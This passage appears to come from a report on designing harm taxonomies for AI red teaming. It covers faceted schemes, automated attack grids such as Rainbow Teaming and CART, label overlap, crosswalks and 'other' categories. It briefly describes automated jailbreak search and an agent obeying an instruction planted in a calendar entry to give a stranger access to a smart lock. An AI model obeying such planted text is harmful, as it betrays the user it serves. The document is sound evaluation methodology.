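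A team can avoid some of this by allocating attacks from the top down. It first sets a number for each main branch, based on how severe and how likely the harms are, then divides that number among the leaves. Splitting "fraud" into eight parts would spread the fraud attacks more thinly without taking any from privacy.

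## Faceted schemes: harms described on several dimensions

In a faceted scheme, a reviewer answers several separate questions about a case, rather than finding the one place in a tree where it belongs. The questions might include what harm resulted, who suffered it and how the attacker got the model to comply. Each question is a facet, and each combination of answers is a cell. AIR 2024 uses this approach on a small scale by pairing discriminatory activities with protected characteristics.

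### Ranganathan and facet analysis

The method comes from libraries. S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian librarian and mathematician, published the first edition of his Colon Classification in 1933. He listed the components of subjects and gave librarians rules for combining them. He sorted the components into five facets: personality (the main thing a work is about), matter (a material or property), energy (a process or activity), space and time. The designers of an enumerative scheme instead try to list every subject in advance, so a book on an unlisted subject has to go under the nearest match.

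Suppose a librarian is classifying a work about research on treating tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays in India in 1950. The lungs are coded as personality, tuberculosis as matter, treatment as energy, India as space, and 1950 as time. X-rays and research are then coded as a second round of matter and energy. The librarian writes the codes one after another, with punctuation marks to show which facet each belongs to, so nobody had to foresee a book on this subject.

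Kwasnik breaks facet analysis into four steps. The designer chooses the facets, lists the possible values for each (the list may itself be a small tree), describes each item using those values, and decides the order in which to write them. She thought facets suit fields where knowledge is incomplete, because the designer can describe a new item just by combining values in a new way, and can add a new value just by extending a list. Facets also let people with different interests approach the same item from different sides. She saw three weaknesses: good facets are hard to choose, the scheme doesn't show how the facets relate to each other, and people find it hard to picture more than two or three dimensions at once.

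Ranganathan's own five facets don't transfer neatly to AI harms. The "personality" of a scam could be the fraud, the chatbot or the victim. Designers of harm schemes therefore choose their own, and the bank message might look like this:

| Facet | Value for the bank message |
|---|---|
| Resulting harm | Financial loss; loss of personal data |
| Method used on the victim | Impersonating an institution; frightening the reader |
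| Person harmed | Older adult |
| Method used on the chatbot | Claiming that the request is for research |
| Channel | Text message |

With this record, someone responsible for privacy can find the message by filtering for lost personal data, and someone worried about impersonation can find it by filtering for that method. The "Scams" label in SALAD-Bench doesn't allow either search. The record also shows that the victim was old.

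Two of the rows contain two values, however. Facets remove the overlap between different kinds of category but not the overlap within one kind. The team no longer has to choose between fraud and impersonation, because fraud is a result and impersonation is a method. But money and personal data are both results, so the team still has to decide whether to record both or pick one.

### Causes and domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository

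The MIT AI Risk Repository shows why designers who set out to build one list can end up with facets. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 777 risks from 43 published documents and tried to sort them all. Some of the existing schemes described how, when or why a risk arises, while others described specific hazards and harms. A cause such as "Diffusion of responsibility" had no sensible place among entries like "Noisy Training Data", so the researchers built two taxonomies to use together. The published version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,725 risks from 74 sources.

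The causal taxonomy has three facets. Entity records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, intent records whether the outcome was expected, and timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each facet also has an "Other" value, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations. The domain taxonomy is a small tree with seven domains, such as "misinformation" and "privacy and security". It had 23 subdomains in 2024 and now has 24, according to the repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

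The scammer's bank message is human, intentional and post-deployment, and its subdomain is "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". If a real bank's chatbot starts asking customers for full account details without being told to, the customers may give away the same data, but the entity is the AI and the outcome is unintentional. A red team would test the first case by writing prompts as a scammer and the second by writing them as an ordinary customer. A team working from a list of domains alone would have no reminder to try both.

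The values within each facet of the causal taxonomy are mutually exclusive, partly because the researchers used "Other" both for risks whose source was unclear and for risks that fitted several values, such as both before and after deployment. In the 2024 version, 27% of risks had "Other" for intent, 24% for timing and 15% for entity. Someone who filters for pre-deployment risks will therefore miss those that also occur after deployment. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span several domains, but they assigned each risk only to the most relevant one.

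### Grids in automated red teaming

The repository sorts risks that people have written about. Automated red teams use facets to decide what to attack.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) crosses ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells where attacks have worked poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and then its attack style. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's existing prompt. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer.

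This procedure counters human testers' habit of repeatedly probing whichever risk area yields results. It also lets an attack that worked for one harm become the starting point for another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested one version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cell. Both had lower attack success rates than the full method. After 2,000 rounds, the full method's success rate was about 92% against two small Llama models and 98% against two other small models. All four models are now long out of date.

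The grid's categories overlap, so one effective prompt could fill several cells with only small changes, a problem that still matters for newer grids. The program therefore discarded any new prompt that was too similar to its parent, which removed about 24% of them. Without this filter, the ASR against Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a standard measure of how alike the prompts are on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A team that looked only at the ASR would have preferred the version that explored less. The grid also kept only one prompt per cell, so it couldn't show whether a cell contained one weakness or many. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor with the same two facets, keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold.

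*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that uses each test result to choose the next test. The system crosses 12 risks with nine capabilities, which makes 108 cells. The risks are things that can go wrong, such as hallucination or an agent expanding its own permissions. The capabilities are abilities under test, such as reasoning or tool governance (using tools only within their intended scope). Each test gets one main risk and one main capability, with optional secondary tags.

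In prompt injection, untrusted text overrides the instructions a model should follow. A model may be vulnerable because it obeys the wrong instructions, uses tools it shouldn't, or has safeguards that weaken in another language. A list of risks alone would record all three failures as prompt injection. The second facet distinguishes them, which is useful because they probably need different fixes.

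Zhang and colleagues use the matrix to plan tests, find empty cells and see where each model's failures cluster. They found empty cells when they replayed existing benchmark prompts unchanged. For six of the seven models, those prompts produced no results for six of the nine capabilities, including reasoning and factuality. A count of harmful requests would not have revealed this gap. CART's own tests also separated models with different weaknesses. On a risk scale that goes up to 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 3.52 for robustness across languages but 0.64 for judgement in specialised domains. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of tests behind each average, and they warn against reading much into small differences.

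However, CART doesn't guarantee a test in every cell. It selects each test by risk and attack strategy, and uses capability mainly as a label or constraint. Its first pass therefore tests each of the 12 risks once, which could leave 96 of the 108 cells empty.

The facets in *Rainbow Teaming* and *CART* describe a test, while *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses facets to separate harmful outcomes from their causes. The paper tested personal agents, which are AI systems that act for a user across services such as email, payments and messaging. Its scheme has ten harmful outcomes, including information leaks and economic harm, and 12 factors that can cause them, including prompt injection, tool misuse and failures of human oversight.

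In one simulated case, a user asked an agent to sort out a billing dispute and send a summary to the billing team. The agent posted the customer's contact and payment details in a chat channel that an outside collections company could read. This was a leak, although the user had asked for nothing harmful. An agent could also leak the same details by obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a document. A developer might fix the first problem by making the agent check who can read a channel, but that check might not stop the second. In a single list of harms, the second case would fit under both "information leak" and "prompt injection".

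Jung and colleagues allow several outcomes per case but only one factor. They balanced their 1,000 scenarios across outcomes but not across factors, because a language model chose whichever factor seemed suitable for each scenario. So if few of the 192 confirmed failures involve memory poisoning, the agents may resist it well, or the language model may rarely have chosen it. To compare results across the values of a facet, a team needs to know how many attempts each value received.

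### What single labels can miss

Suppose a red team measures how often a chatbot produces stereotypes about men and women in two ethnic groups, and gets these invented results:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Group B | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Average | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If the team compares only the averages, it will find no difference between the ethnic groups or between men and women, even though the chatbot treats women in group A twice as badly as men in group A. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one facet depends on the value of another.

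In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) found an interaction in a real model. Their 225 human red teamers held 8,360 dialogues with it in January 2024. A program wrote the instructions for each dialogue from up to five parameters: the safety rule to break, how hard to push, what the red teamer would pretend to use the chatbot for, a topic the red teamer chose and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The groups were four races, three genders and eight combinations of race with male or female.

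The program drew the values at random, which Weidinger and colleagues call "a kind of randomised factorial design". A factorial experiment varies several things at once, so researchers can use the same dialogues to study each one. Random assignment keeps one parameter's effect from being mistaken for another's. If testers had chosen the values themselves, they might have pushed hardest when attacking one group, and the results for that group would have looked worse because of the extra effort.

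Weidinger and colleagues first fitted a statistical model in which race and gender had separate effects, then added terms for their combinations. These terms improved the fit for both hate speech (p = .004) and stereotypes (p = .016). The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this large if the combinations made no difference. Neither race nor gender showed significant differences on its own, so testing them only separately would have missed the effect of their combinations.

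Further analysis suggested that the model was more likely to produce hate and stereotypes about some groups of non-White women, but not others. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so its results are less certain. The p-values don't show how large the differences were, and the study covered one model, in English, almost three years ago. The study is good evidence that interactions can occur, but it can't show which ones current models have.

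### The cost of testing every combination

The number of cells is the product of the number of values on each facet. A scheme with 10 harms, 8 attack styles, 6 user groups and 5 languages has

10 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 2,400 cells

and 20 attempts in each make 48,000 attempts. One more facet with four values would raise this to 192,000.

The *STAR* study gives an idea of how long this would take human testers. Its participants spent 3,236 hours on attacks and annotation, or about 23 minutes per dialogue. At that rate, 48,000 dialogues would take about 18,600 hours, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Automated attacks take much less human time, but someone still has to check enough of the results to know whether the judge is reliable.

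A team that only wants to compare values on one facet at a time needs far fewer attempts. If it makes a single attempt in each of the 2,400 cells, every harm gets 240 attempts and every language gets 480. Weidinger and colleagues similarly argue that an extra parameter need not increase the number of dialogues, provided it doesn't interact with the others. But a team that wants a reliable result for every combination of two parameters needs a sample that grows with the number of values of one multiplied by the number of values of the other.

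Software testers use pairwise covering designs as a compromise. The team chooses a small set of tests in which every pair of values from two different facets appears at least once. Each harm, such as fraud, must appear with each attack style, each user group and each language. Each attack style must also appear with each user group and each language, and each user group with each language.

Here the smallest possible design has 80 tests. There are 10 × 8 = 80 pairs of harm and attack style, and each test can include only one of them, so fewer than 80 tests would leave a pair out. It turns out that 80 are also enough. Number the harms from 0 to 9, the attack styles from 0 to 7, the user groups from 0 to 5 and the languages from 0 to 4. Then, for each harm *h* and style *s*, choose

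user group = remainder of (*h* + *s*) ÷ 6

language = remainder of (*h* + 2*s*) ÷ 5

Every pair of values now appears in the 80 tests. With 20 attempts at each test, the total number of attempts falls from 48,000 to 1,600. Choosing 80 cells at random would miss, on average, about 29 of the 80 pairs of harm and style.

This smaller set of tests can miss failures that depend on three facets together. Suppose a chatbot writes the bank message only when the request combines fraud, a claim of research and Polish. The design includes each pair of these, but perhaps in three different tests. Fraud and the research claim occur together in only one test, which uses one of the five languages, so the design may easily miss the failure. Our four facets have 1,420 three-way combinations, and 80 tests can include at most 320 of them, or 23%. Covering them all would take at least 480 tests, since there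 are 10 × 8 × 6 combinations of harm, style and user group.

Each test in a pairwise design also contains six pairs, so a failure has several possible explanations. The team has to change one value at a time to find out which explanation is correct. Pairwise designs are a reasonable way to look for problems across a large grid, but a team that already suspects a particular three-way combination should test it directly.

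### Objections to facets

Each facet in a scheme should capture different information, but facets don't need to be statistically independent. The result in *STAR* was interesting because race and gender did not act separately. In *CART*, hallucination is a risk and factuality is a capability, and a test of one is usually a test of the other. Where two facets nearly repeat each other, many of the cells add work without adding information, and the designer should probably merge the two facets.

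Kwasnik's complaint that facets don't show their relationships is harder to answer. The table for the bank message lists impersonation and financial loss, but not that the impersonation caused the loss. *X-AgentRed* partly solves this by making one facet the cause and the other the outcome. If a case has two causes and two outcomes, however, only a written description of the case can show which cause led to which outcome.

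Many cells also describe impossible combinations. An agent can't expand its permissions if it has no tools, so the row for that risk is empty for a simple chatbot. Designers can avoid these cells by using a facet only where it applies. *STAR*, for example, assigned demographic groups only for hate speech and stereotypes. But a combination that someone rules out as implausible may later turn out to be a real weakness. Teams can reduce this risk by recording "impossible" separately from "not tested", and by testing a few of the cells that merely seem unlikely.

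Human testers can handle only so many instructions. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five parameters and at combinations of two demographic labels to avoid overloading testers. They add that such detailed instructions may make it harder for experts to use their expertise. A language model can follow longer instructions, which helps explain why automated methods rely so heavily on grids. People can also fill in some facets after a conversation. The red teamers in *STAR* did this for age, religion, disability and sexual orientation, noting which groups the dialogue had mentioned. This makes the records more detailed, but it doesn't ensure that any attack targets those groups.

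The most serious objection is that choosing the facets means deciding in advance which differences matter. The grids in *Rainbow Teaming*, *CART* and *X-AgentRed* have no facet for the victim, and the instructions in *STAR* covered race and gender but not age, so none of the four would have directed a tester to write a bank message for an older person. A scheme can have thousands of cells and still leave out something important about a case. Weidinger and colleagues also found that neither their dialogues nor those from two earlier exercises fully overlapped with conversations that real users had flagged.

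Trees raise a similar worry, but a bad early choice is easier to fix with facets. Somebody still has to notice that a dimension is missing. If a team then adds a facet for age, its old labels for harm and attack style remain correct. The old cases will lack a value for age until someone rereads the transcripts, and for some cases it can't be determined even then.

Colon Classification never caught on widely and is used mainly by libraries in India, partly because a library has to put each book in one place on a shelf, so it needs a single order however many facets describe the book. Ranganathan's codes could also become long and hard to read. Neither problem matters much in a database. Online shops let customers filter shoes by size, colour and price, and the MIT repository lets readers filter risks by cause and domain in the same way. A red team can store its transcripts like this too, although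 it must still choose which facet comes first when it prints a table of results.

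## Overlapping categories and how they distort counts

Two categories of the same kind overlap when one case meets both definitions. The bank message belongs under both fraud and privacy, even if both definitions are clear. A team must either record it twice or leave it out of one category, and both choices affect the counts.

### Overlap, nesting, facets and vagueness

Some cases that seem to fit two categories are not overlaps. *HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful output from leading models, uses 15 categories, including "Privacy", "Fraud & Deception", "Illicit Activity" and "Model Adversarial". Judging by their names, only "Privacy" and "Fraud & Deception" overlap in the bank message.

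Fraud is a crime, so nearly every fraud is also an illicit activity. This is nesting, where a narrower category sits inside a broader one. Recording both adds no information, and the team can fix this by making fraud a subcategory of illicit activity and counting one level at a time.

"Model Adversarial" sounds like a kind of attack rather than a kind of harm, so it belongs on a separate facet. A team should record both the attack and the harm, but adding the number of role-play attacks to the number of frauds makes no sense.

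Vague definitions cause a different problem from overlapping categories. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a safety benchmark for Singapore. The milder level of its misconduct category covers anything "not socially acceptable", and reviewers could easily disagree about whether a rumour qualifies. A clearer definition might settle that disagreement, but a clearer definition of privacy would only confirm that the bank message violates it.

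A long transcript can also contain two separate harms, such as a scam message followed by a stranger's home address. The team can split that transcript into two cases, but it can't split the bank message, because the same request for an account number causes both kinds of harm.

### One hundred successful attacks

Suppose a red team makes 100 successful attacks, of which 60 are fraud only, 25 are privacy only and 15 are both. The counts depend on the labelling rule:

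| Labelling rule | Fraud | Privacy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every category that applies | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| One label, fraud first | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| One label, privacy first | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Leave out cases that fit both | 60 | 25 | 85 |

If the team puts fraud first this year and privacy first next year, privacy failures will seem to rise by 60%, from 25 to 40, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

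With every label recorded, the sum is too high because it includes the 15 shared cases twice:

attacks = fraud + privacy − both = 75 + 40 − 15 = 100

If the team made 400 attempts, its attack success rate is 25%. A reader who added up the two categories would get almost 29%.

Fraud is the larger category under every rule here, but with different case counts the ranking can depend on the rule. If 40 cases are fraud only, 30 are privacy only and 30 are both, putting fraud first gives 70 fraud cases and 30 privacy cases, while putting privacy first gives 40 and 60. The ranking can flip whenever the overlap is larger than the difference between the fraud-only and privacy-only counts.

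Real overlaps can be larger than 15%. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples for testing guardrails, which are safety classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Of its 16,423 unsafe samples, 5,776 (35%) fall into two or more of the 15 categories, so the category counts add up to at least 22,199.

Some of that 35% isn't strictly overlap. In one sample, a user asks an agent about a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys it by giving a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. The sample's labels are "agent safety", "cyberattack" and "non-violent unethical behaviour". "Agent safety" describes the kind of system that failed, which is a separate facet, and "non-violent unethical behaviour" is broad enough to contain most cyberattacks.

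Leaving out samples that fall into several categories can also distort counts, as it does in GuardZoo. Mo and colleagues break down only the 10,647 single-category samples by category, and just 70 of these are child abuse. Another of their examples, a story in which a hypnotist makes a teenage girl perform suggestive acts, has three labels including child abuse, so it isn't among the 70. Sexual abuse of children will often also count as sexual content, so the figure probably understates how much of this material the benchmark contains.

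### What each remedy hides

Recording every label keeps the most information. A reader who knows the figures 60, 25 and 15 can work out every row of the table above, but can't recover those figures from any single row. If a team publishes only the category counts, readers can't tell how many attacks received both labels. Counts of 75 and 40 could come from 115 separate attacks, or from 75 attacks, 40 of which had both labels.

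MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported AI incidents on 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The website explains that an incident can cause several types of harm, "so counts overlap across categories". It adds that "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so readers shouldn't count every rating as a harm. These notes warn readers not to add up the categories but don't give the size of the overlap. Chua and colleagues publish how often each pair of RabakBench categories occurs together. The most frequent pair is severe hate speech and physical violence, which is unsurprising because their definition of severe hate speech includes calls for violence.

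When a case can have several labels, counts also depend on how freely the labellers add them. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) used three language models to label chatbot responses. A majority vote decided whether a response was safe, but the final list of harms included every category that any of the three models had assigned. Under that rule, if only one model labels ten of the 60 fraud-only cases as privacy violations, the privacy count still rises from 40 to 50.

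When a case fits several categories, a precedence rule determines which single label it gets. At YouTube, reviewers who remove a video for several violations record the most severe one. If several are severe, they choose the most obvious or the one that best indicates the uploader's intent. TikTok instead counted every violation in its 2023 enforcement data, so the two companies' figures for a given category aren't comparable.

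Precedence makes the totals add up but hides harms that usually come second. If fraud outranks privacy, the 15 of the 40 privacy failures that also involved fraud disappear from the privacy count. This also biases the remaining sample, because someone who studied those 25 failures to learn how the chatbot mishandles personal data would see no scams.

Merging the two categories gives one count of 100 and removes the double counting. Mo and colleagues did this with hate speech and discrimination, among others, because they often occurred together. But a merged category can hide large changes. If the next version of the chatbot produces 20 fraud-only cases, 65 privacy-only cases and 15 that are both, the merged count is still 100, although privacy failures have doubled from 40 to 80.

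Teams also merge categories for practical reasons. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) condenses the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium, into seven classes because some hazards had too little public training data and others shared features that a classifier could detect. It groups privacy and intellectual property together as information that shouldn't leak, so a higher count in that class could mean more stolen account numbers or more copied song lyrics.

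Redrawing the definitions can remove an overlap. A team could define privacy violations to exclude any case where someone takes data for financial gain. The counts would then be 75 and 25, the same as if fraud took precedence. The definition acts as a precedence rule, but readers are less likely to notice it there. RabakBench, for example, separates hate from insults by whether the text attacks a protected trait. Its list of traits comes from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines and doesn't include sexuality, so homophobic abuse counts as an insult. A reader who expects to find such abuse under hate would underestimate how common it is.

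The safest approach is to record every label that applies to a case, publish the number of cases along with the common label combinations, and apply a precedence rule only when a table must count each case once. This takes more work, because checking 100 cases against 15 categories means 1,500 yes-or-no decisions instead of 100 choices. Two annotators may still choose different categories for the same case.

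### Crosswalks between schemes

Categories also overlap across schemes. Researchers use crosswalks, tables that map one scheme's categories onto another's, to pool datasets or compare systems that follow different lists.

Chua and colleagues tested 13 guardrails on RabakBench, which has six categories. Eleven of the guardrails had their own categories to map. (Of the other two, one only judges whether a text is harmful, and the other can work directly from RabakBench's definitions.) Some of the mappings are simple, but many are not:

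| Guardrail | Its category | RabakBench category |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Model Armor | Harassment | Insults |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate | Insults or hate |
| OpenAI Moderation | Illicit/violent | Violence and misconduct |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts | Hate, insults and misconduct |
| Llama Guard 4 | Non-violent crimes | Misconduct |
| Llama Guard 4 | Privacy | None |

A crosswalk loses information because it converts labels without anyone rereading the cases. Suppose Azure's guardrail flags 100 messages as hate, but someone reading them would find that 70 are hate and 30 are insults by RabakBench's definitions. Mapping all 100 to hate mislabels 30, while mapping them all to both categories produces 200 labels, of which 100 are wrong.

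Chua and colleagues acknowledge this imprecision and report mainly whether a guardrail flagged a text at all. That helps, but they count only flags in categories that have a match in RabakBench. One of the benchmark's examples of misconduct is a request for advice on secretly recording someone. If Llama Guard flagged it only as a privacy violation, the flag wouldn't count, and Llama Guard would appear to have missed the text.

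Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found at least ten incompatible harm schemes among 21 resources covering Hausa, Swahili or French. They mapped these schemes onto six categories, using each label's definition rather than its name, and call the result "a documented judgment, not a measurement". When a label spanned two categories, they recorded both and flagged the split. They also kept the original labels so that others could redo the mapping. The bank message still fits none of the six categories, because none covers fraud or leaked personal information.

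GuardZoo combines nine datasets, and Mo and colleagues relabelled them because mapping the old labels directly "introduces mismatch and noise". Three language models labelled every sample, and people settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed. The paper doesn't measure how many errors direct mapping would have caused, so it's hard to tell whether the extra work was worthwhile. *DANGERLENS* (2026) maps each prompt's old category to a new one without relabelling. It puts taking money and deceiving people in separate categories. The bank message does both, so its new category depends on how the source dataset happened to label it.

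The first label can determine which legal risk a failure counts towards. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) maps MLCommons hazards onto the risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Privacy violations go under cyber offence, and non-violent crimes, which include fraud, go under harmful manipulation.

Two crosswalks in a row lose more information than one, because the second can use only the first's output. Suppose the team labels its 100 attacks with the categories of the WildGuardMix dataset, giving fraud priority over privacy, and gets 75 fraud cases and 25 privacy cases. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) maps WildGuardMix's fraud and cyberattack categories to MLCommons' "Nonviolent Crimes", and private information about individuals to "Privacy". Llama Guard's categories closely follow the MLCommons list, so the RabakBench crosswalk can serve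 as the second step. It turns the 75 fraud cases into misconduct and drops the 25 privacy cases. If the team had given privacy priority, 40 privacy cases would have been dropped.

This chain is hypothetical, but both steps come from published tables. The second scheme had room for many of the 25 lost cases, since a person reading them could have put them under misconduct, which covers illegal acts. The first step also combined fraud with cyberattacks, and no later crosswalk can separate the two, even if the final scheme lists both.

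Small errors also add up across crosswalks. If each crosswalk places 90% of cases correctly, and the errors are independent and never cancel out, only 81% are still correct after two. Information scientists have long known about this problem. The web standards body W3C (2009) included a "close match" link in SKOS, its standard for connecting classification schemes, but software can't chain these links, because A may not match C even if A closely matches B and B closely matches C.

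### Does overlap matter if the goal is to find failures?

If a red team only wants to find the bank message so that developers can fix the chatbot, it hardly matters whether the message counts as fraud or privacy. Overlap could even help, because both testers might find the same weakness. If the fraud tester has a 60% chance of finding it, the privacy tester has a 50% chance, and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

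Guardrails can detect harm without categorizing it well. On GuardZoo, Qwen3Guard-4B distinguished safe from unsafe samples with 77% accuracy before any extra training, but scored only 21 out of 100 for naming the right categories. Llama Guard 3 8B had 70% accuracy and a category score of 4. These results are limited evidence because about half the samples are unsafe, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The guardrails had also learned different category lists, so their low category scores may reflect mismatched lists more than overlapping categories.

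Ghosh and colleagues found that their classifier became better at telling safe from unsafe text when they added nine finer categories to its instructions. One of these, "Fraud/Deception", overlapped with "Criminal Planning/Confessions" and "PII/Privacy" (PII is personally identifiable information), which were already on the list. The researchers attribute the improvement to harms in the test data, such as phishing and malware, that the original list didn't cover. This suggests that some overlap is acceptable if it leaves fewer gaps.

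The argument for ignoring overlap is weakest at the planning stage. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) lists 11 categories, including "Fraud/Deception", "Economic Harm" and "Privacy". A team that wrote 100 prompts for each category could include bank scams under all three of these. If 30 prompts in each of the three asked for a bank scam, 90 of the team's 1,100 prompts would test a single kind of scam.

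Those 90 prompts aren't necessarily wasted, since testers working from different labels tend to write different prompts. Near-copies are wasteful, but nobody seems to have directly measured how many of them come from overlapping categories. Some of the redundant prompts that Zhu and colleagues found in AIR-BENCH may have arisen this way.

Datasets can also overlap. Onuoha and colleagues found a Swahili dataset of 101,014 labelled items built from three collections that were already in their audit. Counting it as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data. A red team that picks datasets by their category names could easily run the same text twice under different labels. It can avoid this by comparing prompts across categories before the attacks begin and replacing near-copies with prompts for less-tested harms.

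## Harms that have no category

A case that fits no category may not show up in the results, unlike a case that fits two. A harm can lack a category in three ways. An unnamed harm is one that nobody has described yet. An omitted harm is well known, but the designers of a particular scheme left it out. An unsorted harm fits only a residual category, such as "other" or "miscellaneous".

Fraud is a familiar harm, but the list for the children's chatbot had no category for it, so the bank message would be an omitted harm on that list rather than an unnamed one. If the designers added "other harmful content" to the list, a tester who came across the message could record it. But a reader who saw 20 successes under "other" couldn't tell whether the chatbot had written 20 scams or explained 20 ways to pick a lock.

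A team can find omitted harms by comparing its scheme with other people's, and unsorted harms by reading the cases under "other". Neither method helps much with unnamed harms, which somebody has to find by using the system without knowing quite what to look for.

### What ends up under "other"

Kwasnik regarded the need for an "other" class as a sign that a hierarchy was built too soon. By that standard almost every harm taxonomy is premature, which may well be true but does little to help a team that needs one now. Removing "other" would force reviewers to put strange cases into categories that don't fit. It is more useful to ask how many cases "other" holds and whether anyone reads them.

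The sociologist Susan Leigh Star observed in *Residual Categories* (2010) that people mostly use residual categories, such as "other", for convenience, to set things aside and concentrate on their main problem. Her central example is the early history of AIDS. In the late 1970s, Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer previously found mainly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European heritage, began to appear in healthy younger men in San Francisco. Many of them were gay, and one early name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency". People who caught it from blood transfusions or through health care work didn't fit that label, and their cases remained unclassified for several years.

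In this case, the problem came from naming a new harm after its first known victims. A red team could easily make the same mistake. If the first ten fake bank messages it finds are all aimed at pensioners, it may create a category called "elder fraud" and then write no prompts about fraud aimed at students.

A taxonomy can also hide severe harms because they are rare. The official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories for occupations that too few people hold to justify a separate entry. Star points out that this rule puts the prime minister in a residual category, and that a similar rule for diseases would put rare cases of bubonic plague in one. Suppose a red team gives a harm its own category only if it accounts for at least 1% of successful attacks. If two of 1,000 successful attacks produced working recipes for a nerve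 agent, they would go under "other", perhaps alongside minor harms.

A residual category also combines cases that people put there for different reasons. Star's list of residual labels from surveys includes "don't know", "refused to answer", "response outside scope" and "incoherent". In red teaming, "other" might mean that the harm is new, that the reviewer couldn't decide between fraud and privacy, or that the reviewer was rushing to finish. A team can separate some of these by offering "no category fits", "several categories fit" and "can't tell" as separate answers, of which only the first suggests a missing category.

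Deciding which harms get their own category is partly a moral choice. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, argue that every category unavoidably "valorizes some point of view and silences another". One of their examples is the US government's 1997 decision to let people choose more than one race in official data. Multiracial people and their families had marched for the change, but many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy. Adding a category to a harm scheme can cause a similar problem. If "scams against older people" becomes separate from fraud, the fraud count falls even though the chatbot is no safer, and a team that watches only that count may cut its fraud testing.

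### The catch-all in Europe's moderation records

The best figures on how organisations use residual categories come from content moderation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" whenever they restrict a user's content or account, and choose a category for each decision. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms over its latest six-month period. The most common category is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

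This pattern goes back to the start of the database in September 2023, when the scheme had 14 categories. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million decisions from the first two months and found that social media platforms had filed 49% of them under "scope of platform service". That category covered nudity, age limits, language requirements and banned goods, among other things. Platforms could add a second category but did so in fewer than one case in 100,000.

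TikTok submitted 64% of those decisions, so the 49% depends heavily on one company's habits. But *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) looked at each platform separately over the first 100 days and found that "scope of platform service" was the most common category on five of the eight largest social networks. Platforms could also add optional keywords for more detail. About 83% of YouTube's statements had one, and it was always "other". YouTube explained that it hadn't finished mapping its own rules onto the EU's list.

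The Commission adjusted the categories when it standardised reporting in July 2025, but it kept the catch-all. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that Snapchat filed 93% of its 2.45 million statements in the second half of 2025 under "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The paper doesn't report a similar problem with this category on the other seven platforms.

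*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof et al., 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and found that 99.8% cited the platform's own terms, rather than the law, as grounds for the decision. This figure sometimes appears in discussions of the catch-all, but it doesn't measure how often platforms use that category, because they record grounds and category in separate fields. A platform that removes a scam under its own rules can still file it under "scams and fraud". Drolsbach and Pröllochs found the same 99.8% in their data, where just under half the decisions were in the catch-all category.

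The usual explanation for why platforms choose the catch-all so often is that it takes the least effort and reveals the least. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) suggests that the scheme itself is partly responsible. The current version has 17 categories, three of them residual. It lists age restrictions and prohibited goods as examples of "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", although it also has separate categories for protecting minors and for prohibited products. Any scam that breaks a platform's rules also violates its terms. This residual category therefore contains most of the others, and a platform can accurately choose it for almost anything.

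Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1, match passages from the terms of 31 online services to the 17 categories. Legal risk and deadlines could not have influenced the model, yet it assigned the catch-all 1,330 times out of 6,225 (21%), more than any other category. In 352 of those cases, it also assigned "scams" to the same passage. However, when one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, she agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all labels in that sample. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the argument, and the overlapping definitions are much stronger evidence.

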